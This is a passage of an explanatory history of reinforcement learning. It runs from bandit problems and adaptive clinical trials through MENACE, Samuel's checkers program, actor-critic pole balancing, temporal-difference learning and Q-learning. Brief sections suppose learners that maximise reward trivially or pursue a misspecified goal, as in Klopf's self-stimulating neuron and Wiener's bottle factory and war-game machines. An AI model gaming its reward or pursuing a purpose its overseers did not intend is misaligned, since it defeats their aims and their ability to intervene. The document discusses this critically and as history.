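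Thompson's rule had no such guarantee in 1933, but it also reaches the logarithmic bound, according to a 2012 proof cited by Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2020) in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*. The bound describes long-run performance and can be meaningless for small samples. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *The True Shape of Regret in Bandit problems*, simulated Thompson's rule on six arms with success rates from 0.5% to 5%. For those arms, the logarithmic formula gives a regret of about 75 after 100 pulls, but pulling the worst arm every time would lose only 4.5 successes on average.

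### The Gittins index

With discounted rewards there is an exact solution. John Gittins, a British statistician, presented it in 1972. His method gives each arm an index that depends only on that arm's own record:

G = sup E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(τ−1)r_(τ−1)] / E[1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1)]

Here γ is the discount factor, and the supremum is over all rules for choosing the stopping time τ from the results so far. The index is the highest average reward per unit of discounted time that a player can expect from an arm when free to stop pulling it at any point. Gittins proved that always pulling the arm with the highest index maximises the expected discounted total. To show how unlikely a solution had seemed, Weber's *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem* retells a story in which someone suggests to a well-known statistician that the bandit problem has been solved, and he replies that it is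 not the kind of problem that can be solved.

Weber's table for a discount of 0.9 gives treatment A, with 3 successes and 1 failure, an index of 0.754, and treatment B, with 1 of each, an index of 0.635. The next patient gets A for certain. If A fails, its index falls to 0.658 and the following patient still gets A. A second failure lowers the index to 0.581, below B's, and the rule switches to B. Both treatments now have an estimated success rate of 1/2, but B has the higher index because there is more left to learn about it. An untried third treatment would start at 0.703, so it would have replaced A after the first failure.

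The theorem requires known priors and arms that don't change when not played. It also requires discounting, which is hard to justify in a trial if the hundredth patient matters as much as the first.

### Tsetlin's automata

In the Soviet Union, Mikhail Tsetlin began working on a similar problem in the early 1960s with much simpler machinery. His automaton estimates no probabilities. It has 2N internal states, numbered from 1 to 2N, and takes action 1 in the first N of them and action 2 in the rest. After each reward or penalty, the state φ changes as follows:

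- Reward: φ becomes max(φ − 1, 1) if φ ≤ N, and min(φ + 1, 2N) if φ > N.
- Penalty: φ becomes φ + 1 if φ ≤ N, and φ − 1 if φ > N.

Rewards move the automaton away from the boundary between the two actions, and penalties move it towards the boundary and eventually across. With N = 1, this is Robbins's rule of staying after a head and switching after a tail. More states make the automaton slower to switch. For coins that land heads with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it uses the better coin 60% of the time in the long run when N is 1, 88% when N is 5 and 98% when N is 10. But a larger N also makes it slower to abandon a bad choice. If both actions fail more often than they succeed, the benefit of extra states is limited. With success rates of 0.4 and 0.2, the better action's share never rises above three quarters.

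Researchers in the United States began studying the subject in the same decade, and Narendra and Thathachar introduced the name "learning automaton" in a 1974 survey.

### What a bandit leaves out

In a bandit problem, an action affects what the agent knows but not the situation it faces next. Giving treatment A to one patient doesn't make the next patient sicker, whereas a can-collecting robot that searches now may run out of battery later. Each reward also results from the action just taken, so the agent doesn't have to work out which earlier actions contributed to it. Training a language model with one score for each complete answer can take the same form.

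This makes exploration much easier to plan. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, note that the best way to learn is relatively easy to compute for bandits, using the Gittins index, but intractable for Markov decision processes in general. In a Markov decision process, a planner has to consider both what it would learn from each action and where the action would lead.

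### Adaptive trials

Few clinical trials have used adaptive allocation, despite decades of theory. An early and damaging example was a 1985 trial of ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, in critically ill newborns. Its investigators drew treatments from an urn whose contents shifted towards whichever treatment was doing better, a randomised relative of Robbins's switching rule. All eleven babies who received ECMO survived, and the one who received conventional treatment died. With uniform priors, Thompson's calculation would give a probability of 90/91 that ECMO was better, but all the trial's evidence about conventional treatment came from one baby. Other researchers ran a second trial with fixed randomisation. Robertson and colleagues report that the controversy discouraged adaptive allocation for about twenty years.

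Critics also object that early luck may lead the method to give most patients the worse treatment, the opposite of what its users intend. Robertson and colleagues simulated 10,000 trials for each of several designs, with 200 patients per trial and success rates of 25% and 35%.

| Allocation | Average surplus of patients on the better treatment | Chance of over 20 more patients on the worse treatment | Expected successes |
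|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0 | 6.9% | 60 |
| Thompson's rule | 95 | 13.7% | 65 |
| Thompson's rule, softened | 74 | 8.5% | 64 |
| Thompson's rule, phased in | 50 | 3.8% | 63 |
| Design that protects statistical power | 17 | 0.3% | 61 |
| Better treatment for everyone | 200 | 0% | 70 |

Thompson's rule gains half of the ten successes available, but doubles the risk of a large imbalance toward the worse treatment. The softened version assigns A with probability Pᶜ / (Pᶜ + (1 − P)ᶜ), where c is 1/2, so a probability of 5/7 would become 61%. The phased-in version raises c from near 0 to 1/2 during the trial. When the success rates were 25% and 45%, even the plain rule had a lower risk of such an imbalance than a coin toss. *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2025) proposes another remedy, giving some prior probability to the treatments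 being equally good. When that probability is 1, the method assigns patients equally, and when it is 0, the method is the same as Thompson's rule.

Another objection is the loss of statistical power, the chance that a trial detects a real difference. Some adaptive designs do preserve power. One aims to give the better treatment a share of √p₁ / (√p₀ + √p₁), where p₁ and p₀ are the success rates of the better and worse treatments. For rates of 35% and 25%, this share is only 54%, and in the simulation the design gained one success per 200 patients. It therefore preserves power but loses most of the benefit that motivated Thompson.

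Changes in the patients over time cause a different problem. If later patients are healthier and more of them receive the favoured treatment, that treatment will look better than it is. In one simulation reported by Robertson and colleagues, a test meant to give false positives 5% of the time gave them about 9% of the time under a variant of Thompson's rule. The figure rose to almost 15% when the control group's success rate drifted upwards by 24 percentage points. Statisticians can correct for this by rerunning the random allocation many times with the outcomes held fixed, to see how often chance alone produces such a large difference. This correction also reduces statistical power. Adaptive allocation also works only if results arrive while the trial is still recruiting. Staff who can guess the favoured treatment may enrol patients selectively.

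*Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) argues that if technology companies use Thompson's rule to allocate web traffic, where advertising revenue is at stake, the case for it in medicine is at least as strong. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a company can test on millions of visitors, learn within seconds whether they clicked, and doesn't have to convince a regulator. A trial may have 200 patients, and its result may determine the treatment of many thousands more. A clear answer can therefore matter more than a few extra successes during the trial if the disease is common. But a trial for a rare disease may include a large share of all the patients there will ever be, which strengthens Thompson's case.

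Some large trials have since adopted versions of his rule, including BATTLE in lung cancer, I-SPY 2 in breast cancer, and REMAP-CAP in pneumonia and later COVID-19. In I-SPY2.2, a successor to I-SPY 2, patients can go on to a second treatment, so a doctor cannot judge the first choice on its own. *Bayesian adaptive randomization in the I-SPY2 sequential multiple assignment randomized trial* (2025) therefore applies Thompson's principle to whole sequences of treatments, and favours each sequence according to the probability that it gives patients the best chance of a complete response.

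## Matchboxes and checkers: credit for a delayed result

In a trial that uses Thompson's rule, each success or failure follows from the one treatment the patient received. A board game gives its result only at the end, after many choices, and a player can win despite several bad moves. The people who built the first game-playing learners in the 1950s and early 1960s had to find a way to divide credit for one result among many decisions.

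### Early designs

Turing's pleasure-pain machine of 1948 would choose at random whenever it had no instruction for a situation. A pleasure signal would then make all its tentative choices permanent, including any that had not helped cause the pleasure. Turing had no computer to try the idea on and, Barto notes, did little to develop it.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built an electromechanical mouse called Theseus that learned its way through a maze by trial and error. Relays recorded the direction in which the mouse last left each square. Each new departure from a square replaced the old record, so once the mouse had reached the goal, it could follow the records and skip its earlier detours.

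Two designs from 1954 used neural networks, which are made of simple units joined by adjustable connections. In his doctoral dissertation at Princeton, Marvin Minsky, later a leading figure in artificial intelligence, described an analog network that learned from reward. Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark simulated a network of this kind on a digital computer. In his essay in Communications of the ACM, Barto says that, as far as he knows, theirs was the first machine learning program to run on a digital computer.

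### A machine made of matchboxes

In 1961 the British computer scientist Donald Michie built a machine out of matchboxes and coloured beads that learned to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). He called it MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine. It always moved first, and it had one box for each position it could face. Michie's *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (1963) counts 287 such positions, treating rotations and reflections as the same. A later account, Chalkdust's *Menace*, puts the number of boxes at 304.

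Each bead in a box stands for an available move, and its colour shows which square to play. The box for the empty board needs only three colours, for a corner, a side and the centre, because all four corners are equivalent and so are all four sides. To find the machine's move, the operator takes the box for the current position, shakes it and tilts it forward. The beads run to the front, where a V-shaped partition catches the first to arrive. The colour of that bead gives the move. The operator leaves the box open and does the same at the machine's next turn.

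When the game ends, the operator adjusts the beads in the three or four open boxes. After a win, the operator adds three extra beads to each box, in the colour picked from it during the game. After a draw the operator adds one, and after a loss the operator removes the bead that was picked. The agent is the boxes together with the rules for using them, and its environment is the board and the opponent. Michie decided what each result was worth. He counted a draw as a good result, which makes sense in a game that nobody can win against correct play.

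He also gave the boxes for early moves more beads. Each colour started with four beads in the box for the machine's first move, three in the boxes for its second, two for its third and one for its fourth. The opening box held 12 beads, so the machine had a 4 in 12 chance (33%) of opening in the centre. One win after that opening raised the chance to 7 in 15 (47%), and one loss lowered it to 3 in 11 (27%). In a fourth-move box with three beads, a win raised the chance of the chosen move from 33% to 67%, while a loss removed that move altogether. Michie reasoned that a more recent move was probably more responsible for the result.

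In its first tournament, of about 220 games, MENACE started badly but was soon drawing regularly. Its human opponent tried a series of replies to the opening move, and by the end the machine was winning most games, partly because the opponent made mistakes.

### Beads for a blunder

Suppose MENACE opens in the centre and the opponent takes the top left corner. MENACE plays bottom middle. The opponent blocks the column at top middle, which also makes two in a row along the top. MENACE should now block at top right, but it draws the bead for middle left. The opponent overlooks the winning square and plays in a bottom corner, and MENACE completes the middle row and wins.

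Each of the four moves gets three extra beads, including the blunder. If the third box still had its original ten beads, two for each of five squares, the chance of repeating the blunder rises from 20% to 38%. The chance of the correct block falls from 20% to 15%, even though the game gave no evidence against it. Conversely, if the machine opens well but loses through a later mistake, the opening box loses a bead along with the others.

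Over many games these errors may average out, because a blunder loses more often than a good move does. How quickly that happens depends on the opponent. If a win adds three beads and a loss removes one, a blunder gains beads on average when it wins more than one game in four and loses the rest. A bad move can easily win that often against a careless opponent.

Michie tried weaker opponents in a simulation on a Pegasus 2 computer, which played about a game a second. When both sides moved at random, the opening player won about twice as often as the other. When the opening player learned against a random opponent, it improved, but neither of two runs reached faultless play. Michie blamed rewards that were too strong, so that early results entrenched bad habits. He also thought learning against random play was far harder than learning against an expert, because the learner meets many more positions.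 When both sides learned, they came close to expert play after a few hundred games.

The simulation replaced the beads with multipliers applied to a move's odds. A move with a probability of 2/5, for example, had odds of 2 to 3. After a win, a multiplier of 2 raised the odds to 4 to 3 and the probability to 4/7. Moves further from the end of the game had multipliers closer to 1, so the result changed their odds less.

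Michie later changed the program to judge each result against a running average of earlier ones. With a win worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, a player whose recent average is −0.5 should treat a draw as a success. If the average is +0.5, a draw is below average, so the program makes the moves that led to it less likely. This corrects for the general level of play but does not show which move in a particular game was good.

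The credit assignment problem, which Minsky named in 1961, is to work out which of the decisions that led to a result deserve credit or blame for it. MENACE handles it by playing many games and using the rule of thumb that later moves matter more. This works when a game has at most four choices to credit and the same few hundred positions keep coming up. Checkers (draughts in Britain) has far too many positions to give each one a matchbox, and most will never come up twice.

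### Samuel's scoring polynomial

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, worked on a checkers program in his spare time and demonstrated a learning version on television in February 1956. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he estimated that exploring every path through the game would involve about 10⁴⁰ move choices, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three choices per billionth of a second. His program instead looked a few moves ahead and estimated how good the resulting positions were.

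The estimate came from what he called a scoring polynomial:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

Each f measures how the two sides compare on one feature, such as number of pieces, freedom to move or control of the centre, and each w is a weight. With the polynomial, learning from one position can improve the program's evaluation of positions it has never encountered. MENACE could not do this because it used a separate box for each position.

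The program chooses its move by assuming that the opponent will always pick the reply with the lowest score. Suppose the program has two possible moves. The opponent's replies to the first lead to positions that score +7 and −3, and the replies to the second lead to +2 and +4. The first move is then worth −3 and the second +2, so the program plays the second and assigns +2 to the present position. Samuel called this value the backed-up score. The actual program searched at least three moves ahead and continued along lines with captures, up to a limit of 20 moves.

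To learn, the program compared the backed-up score with the score it had given the board at its previous turn. Suppose the machine had then been ahead by 2 in mobility, with a weight of 1, and behind by 1 in control of the centre, with a weight of 3. The polynomial gave 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1. If the backed-up score is now +2, the difference, which Samuel called delta, is +3, and the earlier score was probably too low. Mobility should have counted for more and control of the centre for less. The program set each weight indirectly, from a running correlation between the sign of that term's contribution and the sign of delta.

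Samuel wanted the score of the current position to match the score of the position that play would probably lead to. The later score is usually more reliable because it comes from nearer the end of the game. The program could therefore learn during a game, and the final result was no longer the only evidence for judging each move.

The Bellman equation uses this same backing-up operation. In checkers, it takes the maximum over the machine's moves and the minimum over the opponent's. Samuel and Bellman apparently never cited each other. Barto thinks this is most likely because early artificial intelligence researchers had little contact with control engineering and operations research, and because checkers was far from the problems that interested Bellman.

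Samuel also arrived at something much like a discount factor. A second version of the program learned by rote, storing positions with their backed-up scores. When a search three moves deep ended at a stored position, that position's score already took account of three more moves, so scores gradually spread back from the end of the game towards the opening. But with two kings against one, nearly every position is a win, so the scores did not favor a quick win over moving around indefinitely. Samuel therefore reduced each score slightly for every move it was passed back. The program then took the shortest route when winning and the longest when losing.

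### A direction for the learning

Agreement between earlier and later scores doesn't guarantee good play. Samuel pointed out in a footnote that a program could achieve this agreement with terms that have nothing to do with checkers, such as the number of squares on the board. That number never changes, so each score would match the next.

Samuel prevented this by fixing one term himself. The piece advantage, with a king worth one and a half ordinary pieces, was always in the polynomial, and learning couldn't alter its weight. He wrote that if he had reversed its sign, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and learning would only have made it better at that. He described the sign as one of the instructions that define the machine's task. The program learned from changes in predicted advantage, which was tied to this fixed count of pieces,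 and winning the game affected the weights only indirectly.

It did so through self-play. Samuel ran the program as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its polynomial after every move, while Beta kept the same one throughout a game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's polynomial. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, which Samuel hoped would move it away from a set of weights that no small change could improve. Alpha used 16 of Samuel's 38 terms at a time and replaced those that seemed useless with others from a reserve list.

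Alpha won 16 of the first 28 games and lost 12, but its learning was erratic, and at least 20 different terms had the largest weight at one time or another. This was partly due to misplaced credit. When an opponent played badly, Alpha's position improved, and the program treated its earlier score as too low. Samuel made the program adjust less when a position turned out better than its score had predicted than when it turned out worse.

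The program also ignored small values of delta, to keep the weights steady. Large values tended to appear when a spectacular move came into view, so the position just before that move got credit that belonged to the quieter moves that had set it up. To fix this, Samuel had the program keep an earlier position and compare later scores with its score until the difference was large enough to count. He conceded that this might place the credit too early. In the first 28 games of a second, longer series, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. Samuel warned that the two series were not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from taking over Alpha's polynomial during part of the second.

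Samuel, who was no expert at checkers, reported that the program could learn to beat him after 8 or 10 hours of machine time. He rated it a better-than-average player. It had a good middle game but weak openings, and after 28 games it still couldn't win with two kings against one when the lone king sat in a double corner. A later version won a game against Robert Nealey, a strong American player, in 1962, which brought the program much publicity. But Samuel's second paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, still described it as unable to outplay checkers masters.

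### The dispute in *Science*

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Norbert Wiener (1960) used checkers programs to argue that programmers no longer have completely effective control of a machine that can beat them. He thought people might be able to understand such a machine in principle, but it could act faster than they could understand it, so they might see what was going wrong too late to stop it.

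Wiener also worried that a machine would carry out its instructions literally. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could make so many unsaleable bottles that its owner went bankrupt before learning he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on war games could sacrifice the country's survival to win on points, if the rules of the game didn't reflect what the country wanted. Wiener compared such machines to the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200, then learns that factory machinery has killed his son and that the son's employer is offering £200 in consolation. Wiener wrote that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

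Samuel replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces part of his answer. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, and it has no will. He argued that, barring malfunctions, a machine puts out only what people have put in, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

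Samuel was right that his program had no will, but the bottle factory doesn't need one to ruin its owner. It does so by following exactly an instruction that left something out. If only what people put into a machine can come out, then a badly chosen purpose will come out too. In give-away checkers, an example from Samuel's own work, the program would have pursued the wrong goal with growing skill while following its instructions.

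Samuel's phrase "put in" also covers much that the programmer doesn't know. Samuel supplied the terms and the rules for changing their weights, but he didn't know the right weights, or even all the right signs, and he wanted the program to find them. He couldn't foresee the results, even though they followed from his rules. His talk of subsidiary intentions allows for this, but it doesn't show that the programmer would approve of every subsidiary intention.

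Wiener's case also has weaknesses. Beating Samuel at checkers gave the program no power over him. He could still switch it off, restore an earlier set of weights or change the learning rule, as he did between the two series. A bottle factory also runs slowly enough for someone to intervene, since its owner has six months to look in the warehouse. Nuclear war fits Wiener's argument better. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, notes that a president who sent bombers had two or three hours to recall them before the point of no return, but had only minutes to decide whether to launch missiles, which nobody could recall.

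Wiener also gave little guidance on how to be sure that a machine has the right purpose, beyond urging people to use their imagination. Samuel found the faults in his scheme by running it and seeing what went wrong, which is reasonable when a mistake only loses a game of checkers. That method does not work for a machine whose first serious mistake is irreversible, the kind that worried Wiener.

Neither man changed his position. In *God and Golem, Inc* (1964), Wiener defined a learning system as one that adjusts itself to improve its performance by some criterion of merit. The definition leaves the criterion open, so a machine that steadily improved at give-away checkers would satisfy it. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later concern with automation "almost paranoid" and his fears largely unjustified, given how much good computers had done. But hardly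 any of the computers in use by then learned from reward, so their record was weak evidence about machines that did.

### Learning from labelled examples

Barto blames the decline of trial-and-error learning partly on its confusion with error correction. That confusion goes back as far as Farley and Clark. Their 1954 network learned from reward, but they hoped that more complex versions would classify patterns and generalise to new ones. A system can learn to do both from labelled examples, without reward, and their next paper, in 1955, dealt only with classification and generalisation.

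The best-known networks of the following years learned by correcting errors. They included Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron and ADALINE, which Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff described in 1960. If ADALINE's output is 0.3 and the label is 1, the error is 0.7 and the learning rule changes the weights to raise the output. A learner that receives only a reward of 0.3 can't tell whether its output should have been higher or lower. Widrow and Hoff's method needed the right answer, yet they compared it to a boss who looks for a better worker by "trial and error experimentation" with the worker's structure.

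Widrow returned to the subject in 1973, when he and two colleagues studied learning from evaluations alone, which they called "learning with a critic". Barto regards this as an isolated attempt. By then most research in artificial intelligence had turned away from learning towards programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Researchers tended to class trial and error as a "weak method", one that applies to almost any problem but performs poorly on all of them. Michie had ended his 1963 paper by promising that the next in the series would examine how the size of the rewards affected learning. *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning 2* (Michie, 1982) resumed the series nineteen years later, but it dealt with learning in the form of rules that people could understand.

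Confusion is probably not the whole explanation, because researchers also had practical reasons to prefer learning from correct answers where they had them. Samuel had written in 1959 that training a general network by reward and punishment was still far from practical, because the networks people could build were tiny compared with an animal's nervous system. His second checkers paper used an improved form of "book learning", in which the program studied recorded games and adjusted its scoring to agree with the moves masters had chosen. He considered it much better than the method of his first paper.

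## Balancing a pole: learning from prediction errors

While most researchers trained their learning machines on correct answers, Harry Klopf, at the US Air Force's laboratories, was developing his theory that living things are maximisers. In *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems*, Klopf (1972) argued that learning automata had performed disappointingly because they lacked an adequate mechanism for maximising.

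### Heterostasis

Klopf proposed that animals seek heterostasis, a condition in which some internal variable is as high as it can be. Ashby, whom he quoted, had held that most or all normal adult behaviour aims at homeostasis, the steady state of the essential variables. In Klopf's view, animals may never reach heterostasis, because the highest possible level changes with their surroundings. They still need homeostasis, since an animal that overheats or starves soon can't pursue heterostasis, so they work hard to stay alive even though survival isn't their primary goal.

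Klopf concluded by analogy with people that neurons are hedonists. Societies and nervous systems are both networks of similar elements, and both can recover lost functions after heavy damage, so he guessed that a neuron might work like a person. Aristotle held that people aim at happiness, and Klopf extended this to neurons. He admitted that this reasoning was less than rigorous, and he relied on experiments in physiology and psychology to support it. He also applied the idea to families, cities and nations. The analogy is weak evidence for these claims, but it led him to a mechanism specific enough to simulate.

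In this theory, a neuron's "pleasure" is depolarisation, the electrical change that excitatory inputs cause, and its "pain" is hyperpolarisation, which inhibitory inputs cause. The neuron maximises pleasure minus pain. When it fires, the synapses (connections from other neurons) that were active become eligible for change. If more excitation arrives soon afterwards, the eligible excitatory synapses grow stronger, and the same inputs become more likely to make the neuron fire. If inhibition arrives instead, the eligible inhibitory synapses grow stronger and firing becomes less likely. Klopf took the timing from conditioning experiments, which suggested that the effect is greatest after a delay of about 0.4 seconds and disappears within a few seconds.

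The agent here is a single neuron. Its environment is the rest of the nervous system, the body and the outside world, and its reward arrives through the same kind of inputs that make it fire. A neuron could therefore raise its reward just by setting all its excitatory synapses to the maximum and its inhibitory ones to zero. Klopf called this trivial and excluded it from the model, because a neuron that did it would learn nothing useful for survival. He also added a rule that a signal can't strengthen the synapse that carried it, since otherwise repetition alone would reinforce a pattern, whatever its consequences.

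The Air Force project that brought Barto and Sutton together to examine Klopf's theory began in 1977. Barto joined as a postdoctoral researcher with a doctorate in computer science. Sutton arrived shortly afterwards with a degree in psychology, and Charles Anderson, another graduate student, came a little later. Barto recalls in Communications of the ACM that the project only had to deliver reports, and that the professors in charge gave the newcomers almost complete freedom. The newcomers rejected parts of Klopf's theory but kept its aim of maximising reward over time. They also developed his idea of eligible synapses into the eligibility trace, a fading record of which recent states and actions may deserve credit.

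### The cart and the pole

To test such ideas, Barto, Sutton and Anderson used a problem that engineers already knew. A cart runs along a short track, with an upright pole hinged to its top that can fall left or right. At each step, the controller receives the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, and must push the cart left or right with a fixed force. In the usual simulation it does this 50 times a second, and a trial ends when the pole leans more than 12° or the cart runs 2.4 metres from the centre.

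In the 1960s, Bernard Widrow and Fred Smith trained an ADALINE to balance a pole by having it imitate a controller that could already do so. Without a controller to copy, the learner gets only a signal that the pole has fallen, and the push that caused the fall may have come many steps earlier.

Michie, the inventor of the matchbox machine, worked on the problem with R. A. Chambers. Their program BOXES (1968) divided the possible situations into regions and treated each one like a matchbox. Each box kept a record of how long the system had lasted after a push to the left and after a push to the right. Whenever the cart and pole entered a region, the program chose the push with the longer average survival. Because the records changed only after a failure, the program learned nothing during a trial.

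The later program also used boxes, 162 in all, formed by combining three ranges of cart position, three of cart speed, six of pole angle and three of angular speed. In *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) used two simple units for the task. One, now called the actor, holds a weight for each box and pushes right if the weight plus some random noise is positive, and left otherwise. The other, the critic, learns to predict how much punishment will follow from each box. This design is called an actor-critic.

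The reward is −1 when the pole falls or the cart runs out of track, and 0 at every other step. The designers set it by choosing the limits, and it carries little more information than the homeostat's relay. A pole that leans at 11° earns exactly as much as one that stands upright. What changed was that the critic turned this rare signal into a judgement on every step:

δ = r + γp(s′) − p(s)

Here r is the reward, p(s) is the critic's prediction for the box the system has just left, p(s′) is its prediction for the new box, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.95, and the critic predicts −0.2 for a nearly upright pole and −0.8 for one that is starting to topple. A push that takes the pole from nearly upright to toppling gives δ = 0 + 0.95 × (−0.8) + 0.2 = −0.56, and the actor becomes less likely to repeat it. A push that returns a toppling pole to nearly upright gives δ = 0 + 0.95 ×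 (−0.2) + 0.8 = +0.61, and the actor becomes more likely to repeat it. The actor therefore receives a positive reward for this push, although the environment never gives one. If a toppling pole falls, δ is only −1 + 0.8 = −0.2, because the critic had already predicted most of the punishment.

The critic uses the same δ to correct its predictions. The actor multiplies δ by an eligibility trace, which spreads the credit or blame over the pushes from the last few steps and gives the most recent push the largest share.

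### How much the critic helped

Rosen, Goodwin and Vidal report in *Learning by State Recurrence Detection* that BOXES could balance the pole for 72,000 steps after 600 trials, while the actor-critic passed 60,000 steps within 100 trials. These figures come from separate experiments with different simulations, so they give only a rough estimate that the newer actor-critic needed a sixth as many failures.

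Their own simulations give a cleaner comparison, because they ran the actor both with and without the critic. Each version had ten runs of 100 trials, and they stopped any trial that reached 500,000 steps. After 100 trials, the actor alone balanced the pole for 1,578 steps on average, or about half a minute at 50 steps a second. With the critic, it balanced the pole for 131,297 steps, or nearly 44 minutes. The reward, the boxes and the actor were the same in both versions, so the critic produced the more than eightyfold improvement.

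Rosen and colleagues then beat both versions by adding a bonus whenever the system returned to a box it had visited earlier in the trial. With a larger bonus for shorter loops, the average rose to 400,736 steps. The bonus relies on the designers' knowledge that a balanced pole sways back and forth through the same positions. In a maze, it would reward the agent for walking in circles.

The designer also helped the system by grouping situations into 162 boxes in advance. Anderson later trained a network that had to learn how to group situations itself, and Rosen and colleagues report that it took an average of 10,000 trials to balance the pole for 7,000 steps. A system by Connell and Utgoff needed only 16 trials, but it started with information about which situations were desirable. Learning speed on this task depends heavily on what the designer supplies, so it is a poor way to rank methods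 that start with different knowledge.

Barto and colleagues argued in 1983 that a single unit inside a learning network faces a problem at least as hard as balancing the pole. Like the pole balancer, the unit acts without seeing the whole situation and learns the consequences late and indirectly. This restated Klopf's question about the neuron as an engineering problem. Other experiments used the cart to study flexibility. Selfridge and colleagues first trained a learner on easier versions of the task. They also added constraints, such as pole positions to avoid, which the learner had to discover how to meet without instructions.

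### The temporal-difference update

The critic's rule works for predicting any return, and Sutton developed it in his 1984 dissertation and a 1988 paper. After moving from state s to state s′ with reward r, the learner changes its estimate V(s) as follows:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The quantity in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the difference between the current prediction and the sum of the next reward and the discounted next prediction. The step size α sets how far the estimate moves towards that sum. When the values are correct for a given policy, the error averages zero in every state, as the Bellman equation requires. The learner can reach these values without knowing the transition probabilities, because each step it takes is a sample from them.

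In the two-state world of A and B, suppose the agent always moves on from A, collects 1 in B and then starts again. With a discount of 0.9, a step size of 0.5 and both values starting at zero, the first three passes go like this:

| Pass | Error on leaving A | New value of A | Error on leaving B | New value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

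On the first pass the agent learns nothing about A, because the move earns no reward and B still has a value of zero. On the second, the error in A is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and the agent adds half of that to A's value. The agent never receives a reward for leaving A, so everything it learns about A comes from its changing estimate of B. After ten passes the values of A and B are 0.890 and 0.999, close to the correct 0.9 and 1.

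An eligibility trace speeds this up. If A keeps a trace of 0.45 when the agent reaches the reward in B, the first pass raises A's value by 0.5 × 1 × 0.45, or 0.225. Without a trace, the reward's effect spreads back only one state per pass, which would be slow in a task with hundreds of steps.

A learner could also wait until the end and move every estimate towards the return that followed. That would be faster in this small world, since A would reach 0.45 on the first pass. Temporal differences have the advantage when luck affects the result. MENACE added beads for a blunder whenever the opponent failed to punish it. Suppose a learner rates a position at 0, makes a blunder, and reaches a position that it has learned is usually lost, with a value of −0.8. Without discounting or traces, the error for the blunder is −0.8, and the learner marks the blunder down at once. If it then wins by luck,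 the error of +1.8 raises the value of the bad position but does not change the rating of the blunder. This depends on the learner having met the bad position before. If it has not, it has no better basis for judgement than MENACE had.

Samuel's checkers program also compared successive scores, but it needed a piece-count term with a fixed weight to keep the scores tied to winning. In Sutton's rule, the reward r serves this purpose, because a learner that assigned the same value to every position would still get an error each time a reward arrived.

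### Q-learning and what its proof assumes

The values in the table belong to an agent that always moves on from A, and an agent that tossed a coin there would learn only the 0.7 that its own policy earns. Watkins's Q-learning finds the best achievable values while the agent is still behaving imperfectly. Its rule corrects a stored number Q(s, a) for each action in each state:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

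Q-learning takes the maximum over all actions available in the new state, regardless of which one the agent takes next. If A followed an earlier state, that state's estimate would use the 0.9 for moving, even if the agent tossed a coin in A and stopped half the time. Q-learning also needs no separate actor, because the stored numbers are enough to choose an action.

Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) presented Q-learning to control engineers as a simple and direct way to control a system whose transition probabilities are unknown. "Direct" means that the learner improves its decisions without first building a model of the system. Watkins and Peter Dayan published a full proof in 1992 that the estimates converge, with probability 1, to the best achievable values. The proof makes several assumptions:

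- The task is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1.
- The learner keeps a separate table entry for every pair of state and action.
- It tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- The step sizes for each pair add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.

The last condition requires the step sizes to shrink, but not so fast that the estimates can stop short of the right values. If the steps don't shrink enough, random rewards keep changing the estimates forever. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy the condition. A constant step size of 0.5 doesn't, but this causes no problem in the A-and-B world, where nothing is random.

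Real tasks break the other conditions more seriously. Nobody can try every action in every chess position even once, and a robot's sensors rarely show the full state of its surroundings. Even the cart-and-pole boxes don't fully satisfy the Markov assumption, because two situations in the same box can lead to different futures. Large problems also need an approximation in place of the table, so learning about one state changes the estimates for others. The 1992 proof doesn't cover that case, and the estimates can grow without limit. The danger arises when a method approximates the values, updates estimates from other estimates, and learns about one policy while following another, a combination Sutton and Barto call the "deadly triad". Engineers still use this combination, often successfully, but they have to check that it works.

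### Dopamine

In the 1980s and early 1990s, mostly without reference to this work, the neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues at the University of Fribourg recorded the activity of dopamine neurons in monkeys. These neurons lie in the midbrain and release the chemical dopamine over large areas of the brain. The researchers placed fine electrodes next to single neurons in awake monkeys and gave them drops of juice, often after a light or a sound.

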